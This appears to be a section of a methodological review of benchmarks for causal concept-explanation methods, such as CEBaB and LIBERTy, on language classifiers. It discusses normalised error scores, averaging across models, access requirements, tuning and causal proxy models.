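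| Explained model | S-Learner | Random guessing | Score against random | Reporting zero (estimated) | Score against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

Of the models compared, S-Learner does second best on the LSTM by raw error but worst on it by either normalised score. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa is small enough to be seed variation, but the gap between GPT-2 and the LSTM, measured relative to random guessing, is too large for that.

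The random baseline is partly arbitrary because its error depends on how the guesses are drawn. If every random vector had all its probability on one class, the vectors would be longer and the random error on BERT would rise to about 1.4. S-Learner's score would then rise from 0.21 to nearly 0.5 without any change in its estimates.

Dividing by a matching method's error causes a different problem. With Approx as the baseline, S-Learner scores 0.09 on BERT, 0.06 on RoBERTa, 0.17 on GPT-2 and 0.15 on the LSTM. The LSTM moves from last place to second because Approx's error on it is 0.86, barely better than random guessing.

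For L2 distance and norm difference, the best denominator seems to be the score from always reporting zero, because this baseline involves no choices. Cosine distance needs no correction for size, since random guessing scores about 1.00 on every model. Whichever baseline a benchmark uses, it should average over the test pairs before dividing, because dividing pair by pair would give enormous weight to pairs whose reference effect is nearly zero.

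Even a good denominator does not correct a normalised score for noise in the reference texts. Suppose stray rewording adds noise of length 0.2 at right angles to every true effect, so that a perfect method has an error of 0.2. If the true effects have length 0.8, reporting zero has an error of 0.82, and the perfect method scores 1 − 0.2/0.82 = 0.76. If they have length 0.4, reporting zero has an error of 0.45, and the perfect method scores 0.55. A low normalised score on a model that reacts weakly may therefore be due as much to noise in the references as to the method.

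### What an average over models hides

The cosine distances for five classes show how much the results can vary between models. The last three columns summarise each method's four scores in different ways.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM | Mean | Mean rank | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
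| INLP | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 0.74 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 4.9 | 1.00 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 6.3 | 1.02 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 6.4 | 1.11 |

INLP's mean of 0.73 poorly reflects its performance on three of the four models. It has the lowest distance on BERT and RoBERTa, but does no better than random guessing on GPT-2. It also scores 1.00 on GPT-2 with two and three classes, with almost no spread over seeds, so an unlucky training run cannot be the reason. The cause could be GPT-2's internal representations or the code that reads them. Abraham and colleagues do not discuss it.

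These results are not enough to conclude that INLP works on encoders but not on decoders, because GPT-2 is the only decoder here and it also differs from BERT in its pretraining data and its accuracy (a macro-F1 of 0.65 on the test set, against 0.70). A claim about a whole family needs results from several of its members. Abraham and colleagues also implemented T5, an encoder–decoder that writes its answer as text, but they left out its results because a label such as "very positive" takes several tokens, and they had not settled how to process such labels for the explanation methods.

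A plain mean over the four models also gives the encoder family twice the weight of each of the other two. If the three families had equal weight, INLP's mean would rise to 0.78, while CONEXP's would stay at about 0.70.

INLP has a better mean rank than CONEXP, even though CONEXP has the lower mean error and never does worse than 0.74. INLP's rank on GPT-2 shows that it tied for last place, but not how far behind it was. Mean ranks also depend on which other methods are in the table. On L2 distance, INLP and TCAV tie for second place with a mean rank of 3.5, but leaving out Approx puts TCAV ahead, at 3.0 against 3.1, without changing either method's errors.

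A method's worst score across models is useful to someone who wants one method for models they have not chosen yet. It shows that INLP is a risky choice. For L2 distance, though, the raw worst score tends to come from the model with the largest effects. S-Learner's highest L2 error is on RoBERTa, but its lowest normalised score is on the LSTM. Adding models to a benchmark can also worsen a method's worst score but never improve it, so worst scores are comparable only between methods tested on the same models.

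Most users already know which model they need to explain, so separate scores for each model are the most useful result. If a paper also needs an overall score, the mean of the normalised scores, reported alongside the worst one, loses less information than a mean rank.

### Methods that work under different conditions

The methods also differ in what they need, as the next table shows. It includes LEACE from LIBERTy and the causal proxy models of Wu and colleagues.

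| Method | Needs from the explained model | Receives the new concept value | Trains on counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx, CONEXP | Outputs | Yes | No |
| S-Learner | Outputs | Yes | No, except in one later test |
| TCAV, ConceptSHAP | Weights | No | No |
| INLP, LEACE | Weights | No, can only remove a concept | No |
| CausaLM | The training procedure | No, can only remove a concept | No |
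| Causal proxy models | Weights | Yes | Yes |

On CEBaB, methods with more access to a model's internals have not been consistently more accurate. S-Learner needs only the model's outputs, yet it has the lowest L2 error on all four five-class classifiers. Access matters more because it limits which models a method can explain. A user who can only send texts to a model through a provider's interface cannot apply INLP, even if it performs well on BERT.

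Approx and S-Learner also depend on predicted concept values, so the concept classifier's mistakes count against them. Abraham and colleagues trained such classifiers with each of the four architectures. On the test set, the LSTM version has a macro-F1 of 0.82, and the others have 0.87 or 0.88. If the LSTM experiments used the LSTM's own concept classifier, its worse predictions could explain part of Approx's poor result there. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem in LIBERTy by training one kind of concept classifier on the same 500 texts for every method that needs it.

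Removal-only methods cannot make most of the changes tested in CEBaB. Of its 9,768 edit pairs, 5,927 have "unknown" as one of the two values. If every pair counts in both directions, only 30% of the changes are removals. The published errors for INLP and CausaLM combine removals with all the other changes, so they don't show how well either method removes a concept, which is what it was built to do. A fairer benchmark would first compare all methods on removals, then use every change to compare the methods that accept a new value.

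Prompts can also give one method information that others lack. The main prompt in LIBERTy named the concepts to hold fixed and those that may change, which gave Gemini part of the causal graph. The matching methods did not have this information, but they could draw on texts from the same process as the references. The prompt contained no example texts.

Tuning is the least visible of these conditions. Abraham and colleagues ran INLP for ten rounds on every classifier, although linear classifiers could no longer detect the concept after four or five. The extra rounds may have removed other useful information, and a short search might have found a better number of rounds. A fair comparison would test the same number of settings for each method and use the best one on the development set. However, choosing settings by their ICaCE-Error relies on the development set's human edits, so a method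 tuned this way has used counterfactuals even if it never trained on any.

### Comparing methods where both have results

Unequal access leaves gaps in results tables, and comparing averages over different sets of results can mislead. On LIBERTy, LEACE has a combined error of 0.65 over three combinations of model and dataset, all from the disease data. Generated counterfactuals have a combined error of 0.55 over fifteen combinations, so the 0.10 by which LEACE looks worse is not a comparison on the same results. On the three combinations that LEACE covers, the errors are as follows.

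| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The gap shrinks to 0.06, and all of it comes from Qwen-2.5. LEACE is clearly better on T5 and about equal on DeBERTa. Three results are too few to rank the methods, but they do show that we can learn little about either method from the difference in the overall averages.

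If a method has no result for some combination of model, dataset and concept change, the comparison should leave that combination out for every method. Filling the gap with the method's average assumes the missing case is of typical difficulty, but missing cases are often the hardest ones for that method.

### How causal proxy models are trained

Causal proxy models show how several of these conditions can change at once. A causal proxy model is a second network that imitates the explained model. Wu and colleagues start it from a copy of the explained model's weights, so their method needs full access to that model, even though they describe it as a black box. They then train the copy both to match the explained model's output on ordinary reviews and to predict its output on a counterfactual version of a review, given the original review and a concept change.

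Wu and colleagues built two versions of the proxy, which receive the concept change in different ways. The input version adds a special token to the end of the review. For the lobster review, this token stands for "food becomes negative". Training pushes the proxy's output towards the explained model's output on the version of the review with terrible lobster.

The hidden-state version uses a second review instead of that token. The proxy reads the lobster review and, separately, any other review in which the food is bad. Partway through the network, the method copies a block of numbers reserved for food from the second reading into the first. The proxy must again match the explained model's output on the terrible-lobster version. The copied block is the only sign that the food has changed, so training forces the proxy to store its information about food there. Another objective trains a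 small classifier to read the concept's value from the block.

Either version explains a prediction by subtracting the explained model's output on the original review from the proxy's output under the change. This step doesn't require anyone to write a counterfactual.

Training requires counterfactuals, and Wu and colleagues tried two sources. Human edits gave them 19,684 training pairs. They also sampled 74,574 pairs of existing texts that differ in only one concept. The table gives the L2 errors on BERT. Among earlier methods, S-Learner has the lowest error, at 0.74.

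| Method | No counterfactual pairs | Sampled pairs | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Proxy, input version | – | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The hidden-state version also reaches 0.45 with human edits. All proxy results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 0.03 in this comparison, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.45 is far too large to be chance.

The reason for the drop is less certain. Wu and colleagues gave S-Learner the same extra texts, and its error fell only to 0.73. They conclude that the proxies benefit from an explicit counterfactual training signal, and that extra data alone would not have helped much. But S-Learner is a weak control. Its regression has fewer than a hundred coefficients, whereas a proxy starts with all of BERT's weights. The 1,755 reviews are probably enough to fit so few coefficients, so more data could hardly have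 helped. A better control would train an identical network on the same texts with the pairs shuffled, which would remove only the link between each original and its counterfactual.

The sampled pairs allow a fairer comparison with the earlier methods because they require concept labels but no purpose-made edits. They account for 0.11 of the total 0.29 improvement. The remaining 0.18 depends on human edits, and some of it may come from learning how CEBaB's crowdworkers edit, as may have happened with Gat and colleagues' T5 model.

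Human edits also make a large difference to GPT-3's results on the LSTM. With sampled pairs as examples in its prompt, GPT-3 wrote counterfactuals that gave an L2 error of 0.76, worse than S-Learner's 0.73. With human edits as examples, the error was 0.49. The hidden-state proxy had an error of 0.64 with sampled pairs and 0.54 with human edits, so GPT-3 was the more accurate of the two only with human edits.

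Comparing the four architectures also requires normalised scores. With human edits, the hidden-state proxy has a lower L2 error on GPT-2 (0.41) than on BERT (0.45). Normalising by the random errors from CEBaB reverses the order, with scores of 0.49 for GPT-2 and 0.52 for BERT, where higher is better. The difference is small enough that it could come from variation across three seeds. The LSTM, with an error of 0.54 and a normalised score of 0.39, does seem harder for the proxy to explain.

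### The composite baseline and the choice of layer

The "best CEBaB" column in Wu and colleagues' results table lists the lowest error any earlier method achieved on each distance measure. For BERT, these errors come from three different methods: S-Learner for L2 distance (0.74), INLP for cosine distance (0.59) and Approx for norm difference (0.44). The three scores average 0.59, but no single method achieved all of them, and the best one overall, Approx, averages 0.62.

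The composite column is a stricter standard on some models than on others. On GPT-2, S-Learner has the lowest error on all three distances (tied with Approx on cosine), so the column matches the results of a single method. Measuring how much better a proxy is than a particular method requires that method's own row. The composite is also easier to beat in one respect, because none of its methods used counterfactual pairs for training.

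The proxies also had some tuning for each architecture. The hidden-state version places its blocks at the first token of the tenth layer in BERT and of the eighth layer in RoBERTa. In the LSTM, it uses the vector that summarises the whole review. In GPT-2, it uses the last token of the twelfth layer, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and only the last position can draw on the whole text. But BERT and RoBERTa both have twelve layers and process text in the same way, so the difference in layer between them is a matter of tuning. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues list a single set of training settings for all their CausaLM models.

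Choosing a layer for each model is reasonable if a user could do the same. The choice has to use development pairs, and the description of the method should include how much compute the search took. Also reporting the error for one fixed layer would show how much the choice matters.

Wu and colleagues also suggest deploying the proxy instead of the original classifier, since it predicts ratings about equally well and can explain its own predictions. For the LSTM with human edits, the hidden-state proxy's L2 error is 0.42 when it explains its own predictions and 0.54 when it explains the original classifier. These errors are for two different explained models, so if edits change the proxy's predictions less, its error would fall even without better explanations. Its cosine distance also falls, from 0.46 to 0.40, so part of the improvement probably comes from better explanations. Comparing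 the lengths of the two models' reference effects would show how much.

### The exclusive and inclusive training sets

The fair choice between CEBaB's two training sets depends on the methods being compared. The exclusive set has one text per original review and suits comparing methods meant for ordinary data. If all the methods can train on the edits, the inclusive set, which contains all of them, is suitable.

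The proxies and the composite baseline both explain classifiers trained on the exclusive set, so the explained models are comparable. But the proxies with an error of 0.45 learned from human edits, and the methods in the composite did not. That 0.45 should be compared with S-Learner's 0.73, because S-Learner also had the edits. For a user without edited texts, the relevant figures are 0.74 and the 0.63 from sampled pairs. A benchmark could rank methods that use human edits separately from those that don't, with the same explained models in both rankings.

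Changing the explained model's training set creates new classifiers with new reference effects, and it affects the model families unequally. With five classes, moving from the exclusive to the inclusive set raises the LSTM's macro-F1 on the test set from 0.60 to 0.68, level with GPT-2, but raises BERT's by only 0.03. The inclusive set is nearly seven times larger, which may have helped the LSTM more because it had far less pretraining. A difference between families on the exclusive set could therefore partly reflect how well each learns from 1,755 training texts.

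### LIBERTy's five models

LIBERTy extends the comparison to newer and larger models. Fine-tuned matching has the lowest average error on all five models, but its lead varies widely. The errors in the table are averages over the three datasets, and the last column compares them with the estimated error of always reporting zero.

| Explained model | Type | Fine-tuned matching | Next best method | Reporting zero (estimated) | Normalised score |
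|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| T5 | Fine-tuned encoder–decoder | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Fine-tuned decoder | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 | Prompted decoder | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, weights not public | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Explanations of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 have almost the same raw error, but an error of 0.41 is a much worse result for Llama-3.1 because changing a concept moves its probabilities, on average, only about half as much as Qwen-2.5's. On the two prompted models, even the best method is only slightly more accurate than an explanation that always reports no effect.

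The score of 0.16 on DeBERTa needs a closer look because the matching method also uses a DeBERTa model. Toker and colleagues describe its encoder as a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the task's label, and the explained model fits the same description. They do not state whether the encoder is version 3 or which texts it was trained on. If it is the same version and was trained on the same 1,500 texts, the two networks may differ in little more than their random seed. They would then treat almost the same texts as similar, and the method would in effect be using a copy of the model it explains.

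Other results in LIBERTy allow a partial check. On the workplace-violence data, DeBERTa and Qwen-2.5 are almost equally accurate (74% and 73%), but fine-tuned matching has an error of 0.11 on DeBERTa and 0.39 on Qwen-2.5, so accuracy cannot explain the gap. Sharing an architecture is not enough to produce the advantage. Matching with a DeBERTa that was not trained on the task has an error of 0.52 on the DeBERTa classifier, higher than its errors on T5 (0.47) and Llama-3.1 (0.42). The advantage seems to require both the same architecture and the same training task.

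This remains a guess, since there are only five models and they also differ in size and pretraining. One could test it by fine-tuning several kinds of encoder and using each to explain every model. If each encoder did best on the classifier of its own kind, the 0.16 would reflect similarity between the two networks more than matching in general. For GPT-4o, training the encoder on the model's own answers instead of the true labels might also help, because the encoder would then learn which differences between texts affect those answers.

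### Differences in how the models answer

GPT-4o's results depend on how its answers were converted to probabilities. The benchmark uses a probability for each of the three classes, but GPT-4o is prompted to answer with a single character (0, 1 or 2). Toker and colleagues do not explain the conversion. They could have read the probabilities of the three characters from the provider's interface or given the chosen character a probability of 1.

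The published averages are ambiguous. For age in the CV task, the summed change of 0.355 could mean that 18% of the probability moves between answers in every CV, or that the answer flips in 18% of CVs and stays exactly the same in the rest. In the second case, most reference effects would be zero and their cosine distances undefined. GPT-4o's scores would then not be comparable with those of the fine-tuned models, which give probabilities directly.

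The models' tasks also differ somewhat. In the workplace-violence task, the fine-tuned models predict no violence, verbal violence or physical violence, while the published prompt for GPT-4o has it rate the nurse's risk as standard, elevated or high. In the CV task, the GPT-4o prompt includes the job the applicant wants and a statement that every candidate is already a good fit, information that is missing from the fine-tuned models' input.

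These differences may help explain why GPT-4o reacts so little to an applicant's age. GPT-4o was explicitly told to use demographic information, so its weak reaction gives some support to the suspicion that it was deliberately trained against demographic bias. But it was also told that all candidates are suitable, which may make it less likely to change a grade for any reason. Asking GPT-4o the same question as the other models would help separate the two explanations.

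### Model types missing from LIBERTy

The five models explained in LIBERTy all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest with public weights has 8 billion parameters. None of them writes out its reasoning before answering. In a model that does, changing an applicant's age could change the reasoning, and the final grade would depend on which line of reasoning the model sampled. One answer per text would give a very noisy reference effect, so a benchmark would have to average over many answers to both the original and the counterfactual.

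LIBERTy also includes no systems that search for information or use other tools before deciding. If such a system screened CVs, a change in the applicant's age might lead it to look up different material. Part of age's effect on the grade would then come from documents that are in neither version of the CV. Anyone designing a benchmark for these systems would have to decide whether to hold those documents fixed or let them change, much as LIBERTy lets education and experience change with age.
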